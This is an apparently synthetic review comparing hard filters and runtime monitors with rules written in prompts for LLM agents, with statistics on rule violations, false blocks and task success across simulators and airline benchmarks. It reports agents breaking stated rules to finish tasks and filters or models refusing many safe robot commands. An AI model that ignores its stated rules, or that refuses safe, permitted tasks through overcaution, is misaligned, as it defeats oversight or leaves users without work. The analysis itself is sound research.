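A soft preference has no such proof, but a designer can measure how often an agent with a given model breaks a rule on a given set of tasks. When Zhao and colleagues stated their rules in the prompt, the agent still broke them in 70 per cent of ScienceWorld episodes and 39 per cent of WebShop episodes. The WebShop figure comes from 100 episodes, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 30 to 49 per cent.

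These rates are per episode because a rate per action would be misleading in ScienceWorld. Wrong "focus on" commands ended so many episodes early that agents without the filter took only 220 actions in 20 episodes, while agents with it took 625.

A measured rate can vary widely with the model and the environment. Albinhassan and colleagues also tested Qwen models that chose each action directly from images, without a filter. Repeated attempts at actions that the simulator couldn't carry out ended 65 per cent of ALFWorld tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter one. In VirtualHome, the figures were 16 and 0.5 per cent. A designer who switches models therefore has to measure the rate again, whereas a filter's guarantee still holds.

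A count of the actions that the environment refuses, however, includes failures from every cause, such as a missing rule, a misread door or a fallback that skips the check. The proof assumes that none of these failures occur, so a designer still needs to measure the invalid action rate when using a hard filter.

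## Does enforcing a rule work better than stating it?

Agents with hard filters usually differ from agents without them in several other ways, such as their prompts and planners. Measuring the effect of enforcement therefore requires keeping the rule the same and changing only whether it is stated or enforced. Zhao et al. and Wen et al. both did this, with different results. In ScienceWorld, stating a rule had no measurable effect, while enforcing it raised the average score by ten points. In ALFWorld, stating the rules prevented almost as many refused actions as enforcing them.

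### The same rule as text and as a filter

Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-flash, an open-weight model. All three had the same tasks and action limit and could write themselves lessons between episodes. The first version got nothing else, while the second also got a written rule based on earlier failures. For the third, a program turned the same evidence into a guard that blocks the forbidden action. Afterwards, a program checked every version's episodes against this guard and counted the episodes that violated it. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

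| | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, episodes with a violation | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| ScienceWorld, change in score | | −0.15 | +10.15 |
| WebShop, episodes with a violation | 40% | 39% | 1% |
| WebShop, change in score | | +0.08 or +3.3 | +8.01 |

WebShop has two scores for text because the agent's memory kept deleting its lessons. The memory dropped a lesson after three uses unless the agent had succeeded in at least half of those episodes. The agent succeeded only 22 per cent of the time, so good lessons disappeared along with bad ones. The gain of 3.3 comes from a fairer test, in which the same lessons stayed in the prompt for all 100 episodes. Neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero.

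The ScienceWorld violations all involve the "focus on" command. For example, focusing on the substance under test before the thermometer can end the episode within a step or two. A filter that blocks this one command lets the agent continue, so it can raise the score without making the agent better at the rest of the task.

The ScienceWorld violation rates probably come from only 20 episodes, because the method produced rules for 10 of the 30 task types and each type had two test episodes. If so, the agent broke a rule in 14 of 20 episodes both with and without the written rule. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 28 percentage points either way, so the written rule could have helped quite a bit without the test detecting it. With 100 episodes on WebShop, the interval is about 14 points either way. Even so, the results make it unlikely that a written rule works nearly as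 well as the filter.

The 0 per cent figure also covers only violations involving "focus on". When Zhao and colleagues counted violations of every rule, the filtered agent had 78 in ScienceWorld, all of them repeated "look around" commands. They left these out because the rule against repetition was the same in each version, which is reasonable for a comparison. In a separate test with three random seeds, their full method had a violation rate of about 17 per cent, which presumably includes other rules.

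### Is it the block or the message?

A filter that checks finished proposals also sends the model a message, so the gain could come from the message, the block or both. Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects in ScienceWorld, running 60 episodes per version with GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. The agent scored 45.72 with no added rule.

| Form of the rule | Change in score |
|---|---|
| In the prompt from the start | −5.12 |
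| Message after a forbidden proposal, no block | +5.65 |
| Message and block | +8.63 |

The message alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The block added another 3 points, too small a difference to be sure of with 60 episodes. The timing of the text seems to have mattered more, since the agent scored almost 11 points higher with a message at the right moment than with the rule in its prompt throughout. But only the block reduced violations to zero, as the agent still broke the rule in some episodes after getting the message.

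Even a well-timed message often fails to change what the model does. When a guard blocks the DeepSeek agent, the exact rule goes into the agent's prompt and it gets two retries. The agent then proposed an acceptable action in 60 of 171 cases (35.1 per cent) in ScienceWorld and 52 of 59 (88.1 per cent) in WebShop. The rates were almost the same with hand-written rules, at 33.1 and 85.3 per cent, so poor wording by the rule-writing model is unlikely to be the cause of the failures. WebShop may be easier because there is nearly always another button to click, whereas a ScienceWorld agent may first have to find an object such as a thermometer.

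Zhao and colleagues call this a "knowing–doing gap", and more careful reasoning didn't close it. They tried ReflAct, a method that prompts the agent to compare its situation with its goal before each action. The average score rose from 27.5 to 31.9, but the agent completed only 3 of 60 tasks, the same as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Enforcement also worked better when the agent had to learn its rules along the way. Over 100 consecutive WebShop tasks, GPT-4.1-mini broke a rule in 13 per cent of episodes when the system turned the agent's failures into guards, and in 35 per cent when the agent wrote lessons instead. With neither, the rate was 31 per cent. The 13 per cent includes early episodes, before the system had learned any rules.

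### Results for three models

The ScienceWorld comparison covered three models, with 60 episodes per version:

| Model | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule enforced | Enforced minus text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 44.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | +10.3 (+1.2 to +19.8) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.7 | 40.6 | 54.4 | +13.8 (+6.4 to +21.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 30.9 | 36.7 | +5.8 (−0.8 to +12.9) |

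Enforcing the rule scored higher than stating it for every model, but for Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three, the interval for the difference includes zero. Part of the gap exists because the written rule lowered scores. Compared with no added rule, enforcement raised scores by about 10 points for DeepSeek, 9 for GPT-4.1-mini and only 2 for Qwen. A weak model may avoid the fatal mistake and then fail the task for some other reason.

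Some of these differences could be noise. When Zhao and colleagues compared learned guards with hand-written ones over three seeds, the learned guards were 6.8 points ahead with one seed and 3.4 points behind with another.

### When the environment refuses the action anyway

Wen and colleagues compared different forms of their rules on 50 ALFWorld tasks, using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agent's other main aid, a memory of how earlier tasks had succeeded, stayed the same throughout. The last column is the invalid action rate multiplied by the average number of steps.

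| Rules | Task success rate | Invalid action rate | Average steps | Refused actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 21.63% | 20.90 | 4.5 |
| In the prompt | 84% | 12.11% | 18.16 | 2.2 |
| Enforced | 94% | 11.00% | 16.18 | 1.8 |
| Both | 92% | 4.66% | 16.32 | 0.8 |

Here, stating the rules nearly halved the invalid action rate, almost matching the filter. The result may be so different from ScienceWorld's because these rules are mostly about being in the right place and holding the right object, which a language model has already partly learned from ordinary text. Ordinary text would not teach it that the ScienceWorld simulator ends the episode if the agent focuses on the wrong object first.

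The filter also let the last proposal through once the agent had used up its retries. A strict filter would probably have had a lower invalid action rate, so the near tie between stating the rule and enforcing it is weak evidence about strict filters.

### How uncertain is a gap of five tasks?

The agent completed 47 of the 50 tasks with enforced rules and 42 with rules in the prompt. If we treat these as two independent samples, the usual approximation for the 95 per cent interval is

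$$0.94 - 0.84 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{50} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{50}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.12.$$

The true difference could therefore range from about 2 percentage points in favour of the prompt to 22 in favour of the filter. If the prompt and the filter worked equally well, a gap of five or more tasks in either direction would occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.20).

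The samples aren't really independent, because both versions attempted the same 50 tasks. A paired test looks only at the tasks that one version completed and the other didn't. The strongest possible case for the filter is that it completed all 42 tasks the prompt version did, plus five more. The probability of five such tasks all favouring the same version by chance is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.06.$$

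The gap between the filter version and the prompt version misses the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold even in the best case, where the filter version completed every task that the prompt version did. If the prompt version completed even one task that the filter version failed, the evidence is weaker still. An experiment would need about 150 tasks per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

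The other gaps in success are even smaller. Enforced rules beat the combination by one task, and the version with no rules beat the one with prompt rules by two. The evidence for the fall in the invalid action rate is much stronger, because each version took between 800 and 1,050 actions.

### Why fewer refused actions didn't mean more success

Combining the two forms gave by far the lowest invalid action rate but not the highest success rate. Wen and colleagues think that rules in the prompt make the agent overly cautious, because the model has to plan the task and check feasibility at the same time. This would explain why the agent with prompt rules completed the fewest tasks even though it had far fewer refused actions than the agent with no rules. But the agents' totals differ by only one or two completed tasks, which may be due to chance.

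A simpler reason not to expect much from adding prompt rules to the filter is that they saved about one refused action per episode in ALFWorld. A refused action there normally uses one of the 50 allowed steps, and these agents needed about 16 on average, so saving one would rarely decide whether the agent finished in time. In ScienceWorld, by contrast, one wrong "focus on" command can make the whole episode fail.

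*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that use software tools. It tested an agent on a simulated airline service desk whose software carries out any well-formed command, even one the airline's policy forbids. Both versions of the test included the policy in the agent's prompt, and one added four deterministic checks. These raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new seeds gave almost the same gain. The checks added little in a shop simulation whose software already refused forbidden commands.

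ALFWorld resembles the shop, because it rejects a command to put a mug in a closed microwave even if the agent has no filter. ScienceWorld accepts a "focus on" command in the wrong order, which makes it more like the airline. Enforcement should therefore help most where the environment would allow the mistake. A physical robot often works in such an environment, where nothing blocks the command before the arm hits the microwave door.

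### Several rules at once

Most of the tests so far used a few simple rules. Yang and colleagues tested what happens as rules accumulate, using GPT-4 and their temporal-logic monitor on 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, with one to five rules per task. When the agent wasn't given the rules, it stayed within them in 30 per cent of runs. It did so in 62 per cent when the prompt included rules that experts had carefully worded, and in 100 per cent with the monitor. It completed 96 per cent of the tasks with the rules in the prompt and 98 per cent with the monitor.

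The tests on the Spot robot used up to ten rules. The agent with rules in its prompt obeyed all of them in 75 per cent of runs when there were fewer than five, but never when there were more than five. With the monitor, the agent always obeyed them, and both versions completed 98 per cent of runs. The tests covered only two tasks, and the monitor also produced an explanation of each violation as it came up, so the two versions differed in more than enforcement.

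In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The agent with rules in its prompt broke them trying to complete the task, whereas the monitor prevented this. The model seems to have treated the rules as something to weigh against the goal.

Enforcement did worse when the rules were wrong. Yang and colleagues also ran the monitor on formulas that a language model had translated from English and nobody had checked. In a test of the order in which the agent visited rooms, the success rate fell from 98 to 76 per cent and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 84 per cent. The agent given the same rules in English completed every task but obeyed them only 56 per cent of the time.

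Writing rules in a formal notation can also help, even when nothing enforces them. *SENTINEL* (2025), another study of household agents, found that safety rules in the prompt made plans safer for nearly all the models tested, most consistently when the rules were written in temporal logic instead of English. When the agents had to carry out their plans, the share of runs that were both safe and successful remained low, often because of faults in low-level control.

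### Newer models

The embodied comparisons above used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4-flash and Qwen3-8B, all much less capable than the best models of December 2026. Stronger models may follow written rules more reliably, which would shrink the advantage of enforcement. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from software agents.

Some evidence favours stating the rules. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), putting the policy in Claude Sonnet 5's prompt reduced the share of test episodes in which it made forbidden tool calls from 98.5 to 14.8 per cent. The episodes were designed to provoke such calls. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the policy reduced violations from 95.3 to 40.7 per cent. These agents had the general rules but lacked some of the facts needed to apply them, and a filter without those facts would have had the same trouble.

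A written rule's effect can also depend heavily on where it appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed the same rule either in the user's instruction or in a document the agent would find while working. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9 per cent of tasks when it was in the instruction and 64.9 per cent when it was in the document. For six of the 12 models, the difference was only about 0.5 to 5 percentage points. A compiled guard is less sensitive to wording. When Zhao and colleagues reworded the task goals in four ways that kept the meaning, their guards' decisions did not change for any of the 715 recorded actions.

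Enforcement still helped several newer models that already had the policy in their prompts. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, tested the effect of adding a monitor to an agent that already had a plan, on 50 airline tasks:

| Model | Episodes without a violation, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% → 100% | 54% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% → 100% | 62% → 62% |

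The monitor stopped every violation of the formal rules, but the agents completed at most three more tasks. He et al. report a larger rise in success, from 38 to 62 per cent for Gemini, because they don't count a task as successful if the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, still broke a rule in 18 per cent of airline tasks with the policy in its prompt but no enforcement. Reddy et al. found that their checks raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and they didn't repeat the test.

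Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *ContextCov* (2026), 88.3 per cent of an agent's final code changes followed the project's written instructions when a program enforced them during the work, compared with 67.0 per cent without enforcement. When a language model reviewed the work instead, the share fell to 50.3 per cent.

Blocking can also make an agent less compliant. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on set procedures with simple arithmetic tools. One version blocked a forbidden call and gave a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it exactly. This improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two that had already scored well. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, which removed the chance to recover from mistakes. For three models, this led to lower compliance than no enforcement.

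More recent work on robots suggests that knowing a rule and acting on it are different abilities. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents unusual rules for simulated tabletop tasks, such as the order in which to stack objects. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, answered 98 per cent of questions about the rules correctly but completed only 20 per cent of the tasks. Fine manipulation is difficult for these agents, so many of the failures may have nothing to do with the rules. The benchmark also has no version in which a filter enforces the rules.

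## How often do filters block legitimate actions?

The published figures vary widely. Wen and colleagues' six ALFWorld rules blocked none of 644 accepted actions, while Liu and colleagues' OntoGuard blocked 31 of 200 actions that experts had taken. The ALFWorld test was more favorable because the same 644 actions had been used to select the rules. The ALFWorld rules also mostly describe physical preconditions, whereas many of OntoGuard's describe expert habits.

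### Two kinds of error

A filter can block a legitimate action or let an invalid one through.

| | Filter allows it | Filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate action | Correct | False block |
| Invalid action | Missed block | Correct |

Two standard measures summarise these errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{invalid actions blocked}}{\text{all actions blocked}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{invalid actions blocked}}{\text{all invalid actions}}.$$

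Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 20 are invalid, and the filter blocks 18 of the invalid actions and 6 of the legitimate ones. Its precision is 18/24, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 18/20, or 90 per cent. Its false block rate, the share of legitimate actions that it blocks, is 6/80, or 7.5 per cent. Recall and the false block rate are of little use separately, because a filter can achieve perfect recall by blocking everything and a false block rate of zero by blocking nothing.

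### When blocking pays

The two errors can have very different costs. Let $C_{\text{block}}$ be the cost of a false block, $C_{\text{exec}}$ the cost of executing an invalid action, and $q$ the chance that the action in question is invalid. Blocking it is a mistake with probability $1-q$, so the expected cost is $(1-q)\,C_{\text{block}}$. Allowing it has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{exec}}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

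$$q\,C_{\text{exec}} > (1-q)\,C_{\text{block}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{exec}}}.$$

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula in computer security to set how suspicious an event must be to justify an alert.

Suppose a false block carries a penalty of 10 because the agent has to find a longer way to do the task. If an invalid action carries a penalty of only 1, because the simulator rejects it and the agent loses a step, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the action would break something the robot can't repair, with a penalty of 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09. A rule that is right half the time would be worth enforcing in the second case but not in the first.

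For a fixed rule, $q$ is the rule's precision on the actions the agent proposes. A designer can estimate $q$ from logs and compare it with the threshold.

The formula assigns no penalty to a correct block, but the model has to make a new proposal after any block. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which is about when a language model should hand a decision to someone else, assumes that the penalty for holding back is the same whether or not the action would have been wrong. The threshold is then $C_{\text{block}}/C_{\text{exec}}$. In the example, this gives 0.10 for the irreversible mistake and 10 for the minor one. No probability can reach 10, so the filter should never block in the second case.

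The harm from a false block is hard to estimate because it depends on what else the agent can do. If a filter stops an agent from opening the microwave while holding an egg, the agent can put the egg down first. But if a rule wrongly forbids taking anything from a countertop, and the only mug is on a countertop, the agent fails the task no matter how often it retries.

### OntoGuard's test on 400 actions

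Liu and colleagues tested their filter separately from the agent on 400 proposed actions, each paired with a ScienceWorld state. Half were valid actions from expert episodes. The other half were invalid actions by ReAct, a standard agent that alternates written reasoning with actions and has no filter. For comparison, GPT-4 judged the same actions without rules.

They report a precision of 98.5 per cent and a recall of 84.5 per cent for OntoGuard, but they count valid actions as the positive cases. Their figures therefore mean that 98.5 per cent of the actions it allowed were valid, and that it allowed 84.5 per cent of the valid ones. GPT-4 scored 76.5 and 94.0 per cent. In numbers of actions, this comes to:

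| | Valid actions blocked, out of 200 | Invalid actions allowed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| OntoGuard | 31 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-4 without rules | 12 | About 58 |

OntoGuard missed far fewer invalid actions, but it blocked more than twice as many valid ones. Its false block rate was 15.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 21 per cent.

Half the actions in this test were invalid, a much higher share than most agents produce. In Wen and colleagues' ALFWorld logs, about 20 per cent were. At that share, a filter with OntoGuard's error rates would correctly block about 197 of every 1,000 proposed actions and wrongly block about 124, so nearly 40 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes. If only 5 per cent of proposed actions were invalid, about three quarters of the blocks would be mistakes. Blocking would then do more good than harm only if an invalid action were, on average, more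 than about three times as harmful as a false block. The filter therefore becomes harder to justify as the language model improves, unless the remaining errors are serious.

The choice of test actions probably made the filter look better than it is. The rules came from expert logs, so they should suit expert actions better than unusual but valid ones. Liu and colleagues also picked invalid actions that had caused an error or broken a physical constraint. Such actions are probably easier to catch than ones that are merely out of order.

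They defend the filter's caution on the grounds that an irreversible mistake does far more harm than a false block, which "results only in a replanning step". The agent's scores partly support this. Experts need an average of 94 actions for the long ScienceWorld tasks. At a false-block rate of 15.5 per cent, an agent that proposed the same actions would have about 15 of them wrongly blocked per episode. The agent with OntoGuard still averaged 88 points out of 100 on these tasks, so it must have recovered from most of its false blocks, unless they were concentrated in a few tasks.

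But a false block can do more than add a replanning step. If the filter rejects a fixed number of proposals in a row, the algorithm returns a failure. The defence also applies only to mistakes that the agent can't undo, and many invalid ScienceWorld commands just waste a step.

### Shortcuts and alternative wirings

Liu and colleagues also ran the agent without the rules about the order of actions. In task 7-1, the agent has to find the longest-lived animal, which takes an expert only seven actions. It scored 91.60 with all the rules and 98.50 without the ordering rules. They attribute the difference to shortcuts that the ordering rules blocked.

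Three other task types also scored higher without the ordering rules: building a circuit, testing whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, and finding a plant. But 24 of the 30 task types scored lower, and two stayed at 100. The largest drop, from 96.30 to 82.00, was in a genetics task that takes experts about 130 actions. Ordering rules seem to help most in long procedures and to get in the way mainly in short tasks. These scores are the best of three runs, so they leave out runs that a false block may have ruined. Without figures for the spread between runs, a gap of a few points could also be due to chance.

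The evidence is stronger for the conductivity task, 3-4, because Liu and colleagues also averaged its success rate over three runs of 100 episodes. The unfiltered ReAct agent succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes and the agent with OntoGuard in 78 per cent. If the episodes were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the gap would be about 4 to 16 percentage points, but the test set has only ten variations of this task, so the real uncertainty is larger. The filter didn't prevent errors here either. With OntoGuard, the agent finished 83 per cent of episodes without a simulator error, compared with 91 per cent for ReAct.

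Liu and colleagues blame the loss on the blocking of alternative wirings. However, DGAP, whose learned score favours expert-like actions, succeeded only 77 per cent of the time. Some of the loss may therefore come from copying experts too closely, which can happen with either a hard filter or a soft preference.

### Two filters in a competitor's test

Zhao and colleagues report the worst results for filters, in a comparison of their own method, MetaAct, with OntoGuard and AgentSpec. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the task or asking the user. The table gives task success rates with DeepSeek-V4-flash.

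| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no filter | 85.1% | 5.0% | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| AgentSpec | 33.6% | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| OntoGuard | 29.9% | 6.7% | 78.3% | 4.0% |

In ALFWorld, the agent completed 114 of 134 tasks without a filter, 45 with AgentSpec and 40 with OntoGuard. Both drops are far too large to be chance. In TextCraft, however, the agent did better with OntoGuard than without a filter, and the ScienceWorld results differ by only one or two tasks out of 60.

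Zhao and colleagues don't report how many legitimate actions the two filters blocked, so false blocks are a likely but unmeasured explanation. Token use gives some hints. With OntoGuard, the agent used about 66,000 tokens per ALFWorld episode, compared with 40,000 for ReAct, as repeated blocks and retries would cause. With AgentSpec, it used only about 5,000 per TextCraft episode, compared with 50,000, so many episodes probably ended early. The AgentSpec agent also averaged a score of zero in WebShop, even though the scoring gives partial credit, so it may never have managed to buy anything.

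These results are hard to reconcile with what the filters' designers found. OntoGuard's average ScienceWorld score was 89.6 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 34.1 in Zhao and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 and took the best of three runs, which explains part of the gap. ReAct, which has no filter, also scored lower in the later test, with 27.5 compared with 36.4. Liu and colleagues never tested OntoGuard in ALFWorld, so someone else had to adapt it, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. The ALFWorld figures therefore show that these versions of the two filters failed there, but better adaptations might have worked. MetaAct had no rules in ALFWorld, so its success rate of 95.5 per cent doesn't show that a better filter would have avoided the problem.

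AgentSpec found a much smaller loss on a simulated household robot. With hand-written rules, the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. Without the rules, it had carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in some categories, and the rules reduced this to zero in all of them.

Part of the difference may come from who wrote the rules. Zhao and colleagues' version of AgentSpec used rules written by a language model. Wang, Poskitt and Sun also tried model-written rules, and one of them banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Their hand-written rule blocks pouring only if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet.

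### More rules, more blocks

Rules that work well separately can block too much when combined. When Zhao and colleagues combined their ScienceWorld rules, the share of actions blocked rose from 35 to 51 per cent. These figures include correct blocks, so they aren't false block rates. But adding a rule doesn't make more actions invalid, so unless the smaller rule sets had missed many invalid actions, much of the increase must be false blocks.

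Small false block rates add up when several guards check each action. Zhao and colleagues' candidate guards had a false block rate of 8.43 per cent overall and 2.48 per cent among those that passed the replay test. Ten guards with the lower rate would together block about 22 per cent of legitimate actions if their errors were independent.

Correct rules don't have this problem, but they can make a task much longer. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with ten rules, the Spot robot had to put a book on a shelf, which normally takes five actions. It needed 17, because the rules also made it turn on the coffee machine, deliver the mail, and visit the television and a statue. The monitor correctly blocked four proposals.

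Mistranslated rules did less damage in Yang and colleagues' simulated household tasks than in their room-order test. In the household tasks, they lowered the success rate from 98 to 88 per cent and the share of runs that obeyed the intended rules from 100 to 94 per cent.

### Robots that refuse safe tasks

Some filters for robots judge a whole command before the robot plans anything. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called SafeGate. A language model lists the hazards in a command, and deterministic rules then use that list to accept the command, reject it or ask the user for more information.

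Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two other robot safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models that judged commands directly. The test included 83 safe and 100 unsafe commands. A request for more information counts as a block because the robot doesn't start the task. The last two columns apply the hypothetical penalties from earlier, with 10 for each false block and either 1 or 100 for each unsafe command that gets through.

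| | Safe commands blocked | Unsafe commands allowed | Total cost if an unsafe command costs 1 | Total cost if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| SafeGate | 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| SELP | 12 | 26 | 146 | 2,720 |
| RoboGuard | 21 | 39 | 249 | 4,110 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 0 | 730 | 730 |

Every option except SafeGate is worse than no filter if unsafe commands do little harm. If they do serious harm, even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which blocked 88 per cent of the safe commands, is far better than SELP. The penalty of 10 for false blocks is probably too high for GPT-4o, because all 40 of its false blocks were requests for more information, which a user could answer in a sentence.

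SafeGate blocked fewer safe commands and allowed fewer dangerous ones than SELP and RoboGuard, so a filter can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. But its designers wrote the benchmark and ran the rival systems themselves, and the difference between SafeGate and SELP on safe commands isn't statistically significant. They also tested SafeGate on 30 simulated household scenarios, and it blocked every command. All 30 scenarios were dangerous, so a filter that blocked everything would have done just as well.

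False blocks lead fairly directly to failed tasks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which mostly covers learned filters, an unguarded agent completed 61.87 per cent of safe tasks. Completion fell to 59.20 per cent with a guardrail that had a false alarm rate of 2.68 per cent, and to 45.15 per cent with one that had a rate of 26.76 per cent.

When the agent can plan around a block, the main effect is extra work. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports on a shield that refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary episode and only 2.4 per episode with injected malicious instructions. In a separate controlled comparison, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

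False alarm rates look much higher per run than per action. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), earlier work found that formal monitors raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. If each run had 20 independent actions, a false alarm rate of about 1.7 per cent per action would produce that figure. The paper itself is about guards that block an action because something has changed since the agent last looked. Such a guard might stop a robot from putting a mug in the microwave because someone moved a chair.

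### Guardrails with no loss of success

The best evidence that hard rules needn't reduce success comes from software agents. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested symbolic guardrails, which are deterministic checks in ordinary program code. One check lets an airline agent cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt, whether or not it had guardrails. The tests covered an airline service desk (τ²-Bench), an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and an assistant for medical records (MedAgentBench).

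| Test and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed, without and with guardrails | p-value for the change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% | < 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% | < 0.01 |

With the guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, and success rose in every test. Hong and colleagues think success rose because a block comes with an explanation, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. Reddy and colleagues give a similar reason for the gains on their airline desk, where a forbidden change to the records can make a task impossible to complete.

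Hong and colleagues didn't count false blocks. A guardrail can block some legitimate actions and still raise the success rate if it prevents more failures than it causes. GPT-5's net gain on the τ²-Bench test was only one task out of 50, which could mean that it gained five tasks and lost four.

False blocks are also likely to be less common in this setting than in a kitchen. The company's policy defines which actions are legitimate, so a check that implements the policy correctly can't block a legitimate one. The check also reads the ticket's owner from the same database that the agent changes, whereas a robot's filter relies on a symbolic state that may be wrong. Hong and colleagues left robotics out of their review of benchmarks.

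Hong and colleagues could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements they examined. The rest concerned matters such as tone, made-up information and common sense. One forbids an airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest that a designer could make this enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This stricter rule would guarantee compliance, but it would also wrongly block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like some money back".

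*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), however, tested gates on τ²-Bench and found no significant effect on task success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that no existing method is sound, complete and scalable while also accounting for what actions mean and keeping the agent as useful as before.

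## How much do filters raise task success?

The cleanest test runs the same agent on the same tasks with the filter on and off. In experiments of this kind, the gain in task success ranges from nothing to 66 percentage points, and both extremes come from the same study. A simple equation helps to explain the spread:

$$\Delta = f\,r - h.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the task success rate, $f$ is the share of episodes that fail because of an action the filter would stop, and $r$ is the share of those episodes that the agent completes once the filter has stopped the action. The last term, $h$, is the share of episodes that the agent would have completed without the filter but fails because of false blocks.

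Albinhassan and colleagues' tests of unfiltered Qwen models in ALFWorld show how $f$ limits the gain. The 27-billion-parameter model completed 26.9 per cent of tasks, and another 15 per cent ended because it chose actions that the simulator couldn't carry out. Blocking those actions could therefore raise its success rate to about 42 per cent at most. For the 4-billion-parameter model, $f$ was 65 per cent, so the possible gain was much larger. But that model completed only 1.5 per cent of tasks, so even with those actions blocked, it would probably fail most of the affected tasks in some other way.

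### The same agent with and without a filter

Wen and colleagues ran all 134 ALFWorld test tasks with and without their filter. They also tested with and without a memory that retrieves plans and excerpts from earlier successful episodes.

| | Tasks completed | Task success rate | Invalid action rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 103 | 76.87% | 16.73% | 22.57 |
| Filter only | 121 | 90.30% | 12.98% | 20.30 |
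| Memory only | 115 | 85.82% | 26.33% | 20.49 |
| Both | 127 | 94.78% | 11.81% | 14.60 |

With the filter, the agent completed 18 more tasks when it had no memory and 12 more when it had the memory. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the 95 per cent intervals for the two gains are about 5 to 22 percentage points and 2 to 16 percentage points. This is the best evidence that a filter can raise task success in a household simulator, although "filter" here includes the error messages, suggested corrections and up to five retries per action. An agent without the filter gets none of these extra model calls.

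The memory raised the success rate even though it made invalid actions more common. Multiplying the invalid action rate by the number of steps gives about 3.8 refused actions per episode with neither component and 5.4 with the memory alone. The agent may have been copying steps from another kitchen without checking that they suited this one. Most refused actions in ALFWorld use up only one step, so a better plan can easily make up for a few of them.

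The size of the filter's benefit is a little surprising, since on its own it prevented only about one refused action per episode. Refused actions probably cluster in episodes where the agent is stuck in a loop, so a filter that breaks a few of these loops can save many tasks without changing the average number of refused actions much. Wen and colleagues don't report how the refused actions were distributed, so this is a guess.

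Bui and colleagues tested SAGE's gate on four kinds of planner, using 38 tasks in AI2-THOR. They measured step success, the share of steps that the simulator accepts. The gate raised it by 0.107 for a planner that writes the whole plan in one call, 0.081 for one that reasons in writing first, 0.041 for one that splits the task into sub-goals, and 0.016 for SAGE, which already checks its plans as it writes them.

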